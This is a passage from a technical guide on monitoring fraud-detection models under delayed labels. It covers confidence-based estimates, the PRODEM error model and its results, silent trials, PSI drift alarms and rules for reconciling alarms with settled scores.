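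Delay alone caused much less error in estimated recall than missing outcomes did. In a simulation where every label arrived after about 25 cases, the estimate was off by less than 0.01 on average, with or without the correction. When positives took longer to confirm than negatives, the average error was −0.003 without the correction and +0.055 with it. Most pending cases were then positives, but the correction counted each one only as its estimated probability of being positive. It therefore left out many positives, especially unflagged ones, which made recall look too high.

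### Estimates that use no current labels

Confidence-based estimation applies the same idea to a period with no labels. The evaluator adds up the calibrated probabilities and estimates precision and recall from the totals. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, no label arrived in time to count, but estimated recall was within 0.01 of the true value on average, though the simulated stream had no drift.

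If customers instead begin to make many genuine payments that look like last year's fraud, the model still gives those payments high probabilities, so estimated precision stays high while real precision falls. A change in the base rate also biases the estimates. If fraud halves but individual frauds look the same as before, the average probability falls too little, because the model learned its probabilities at the old base rate.

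*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents PRODEM, which uses a second model to predict a fraud model's mistakes. The team developed it at Mastercard, where fraud labels arrive one to six months late. When the second model predicts an error, PRODEM counts the payment as a false positive if the fraud model flagged it and as a missed fraud if it didn't. PRODEM raises an alarm if, for example, estimated false positives rise more than 25% above their starting level.

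The team tested it on nine months of payment data and nine months of account data. They trained the fraud model on months 1 and 2 and the error model on month 3, then tested both on months 4 to 9. PRODEM raised its alarm in the fourth test month on both datasets, while four simpler methods took until the fifth or sixth. Its estimates followed the direction of the real changes, but their size was sometimes well off:

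| Change over the test period | Actual | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, payments | +201% | +170% |
| False positives, accounts | +173% | +144% |
| Share of fraud value caught, payments | −56% | −34% |
| Share of fraud value caught, accounts | −32% | −51% |

The test was easier than live use. It used the error model from month 4, although that model needed labels from month 3, some of which would not arrive until month 9 in live use. The published formula for the share of fraud value caught also divides by the true total value of fraud, which a bank doesn't know while labels are pending. Since the alarm counts false positives without adjusting for volume, a 30% rise in payments could set it off even if the model performed as before. Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on only two datasets, both with serious deterioration, so the results don't show how often it would raise an alarm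 about a model that hasn't deteriorated.

These methods have different blind spots:

| Estimate | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based estimation | The probabilities are still calibrated | A change in how features relate to outcomes |
| PRODEM | The model still makes the same kinds of mistakes | Mistakes of a new kind |
| Comparing current scores with old ones | Changes in performance also change the scores | New frauds that score like genuine payments |

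All three rely on features and model outputs. If the outcomes change but the features don't, none of these estimates can change either.

### Run a silent trial before launch

In a silent trial, the new model scores live cases while the current system still makes every decision. The bank stores the new model's predictions.

Some problems show up within days. A feature that was complete in the historical records may arrive too late for a live prediction, or the model may flag far more payments than the bank expected from the dated test. After six months, the labels have settled and the bank can compare the two systems directly on the same cases. In the running example, one month of trial data would give a fairly precise estimate of recall. The bank still can't learn from the trial how payments blocked by the current system would have turned out.

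Waiting six months before launch may do more harm than good. If the new model did well on the dated tests and the first weeks of the trial show no problems, the bank can use it for a small share of decisions and gradually expand its use. The bank will still get the model's first settled score from the stored trial predictions.

### Set an early alarm and keep a settled score

After launch, the bank needs a few signals that react quickly. arc42's *Fraud detection drift detected within 1 hour* gives an example specification that uses the Population Stability Index (PSI), which measures how far the distribution of scores has moved. For each range of scores, the change in the share of cases is multiplied by the logarithm of the current share divided by the old share, and PSI is the sum of these products. The specification requires an alert within an hour if PSI reaches 0.20 in two consecutive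 15-minute windows.

That threshold can be too high for rare events. In the running example, the flagged share rises from 5.75% to 11.4%, but the PSI is only 0.04 when calculated over two ranges, flagged and not flagged. Using more ranges could raise the PSI, but a separate alarm on the flagged share is simpler.

The first confirmed frauds are another early signal, as long as the bank compares each month with earlier months at the same age. Suppose 350 of a month's 1,000 frauds normally have labels after 30 days, and the model usually catches 85% of those 350. The margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points, so a fall to 78% would justify an alarm. Quickly confirmed frauds are easier to catch, so comparing the 78% with the settled recall of 80% would hide most of the fall. A lender can track missed early payments in the same way. *Mind the Gap* describes how Meta trained models of nonpayment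 on short-term signals, accepting noisier labels to get more recent ones, which increased revenue in a live deployment.

Once labels settle, the bank should calculate recall, the false-positive rate and precision for each month and store them with the model's version. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes judging such evidence by its completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness. A dashboard could show completeness and freshness next to each metric, for example "June payments, 96% of expected labels".

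### Decide in advance what to do when they disagree

Before launch, the team should agree on a rule for what to do when an alarm and a settled score seem to disagree. The first step is to check that both cover the same cases, because an alarm in December doesn't contradict a good score for June.

- **An alarm with no settled score yet** is a reason to investigate. The team looks for broken inputs and has staff check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged cases. If the sample confirms the problem, the team retrains the model or returns to the previous one.
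- **An alarm followed by a good settled score for the same month** was probably false. The settled score takes priority, and the team adjusts the alarm if this keeps happening.
- **A bad settled score with no earlier alarm** means the alarm missed a real decline. The team should assume that every month since then may be affected too, even if the alarm is still silent, and check a sample of current cases before relying on the model again.
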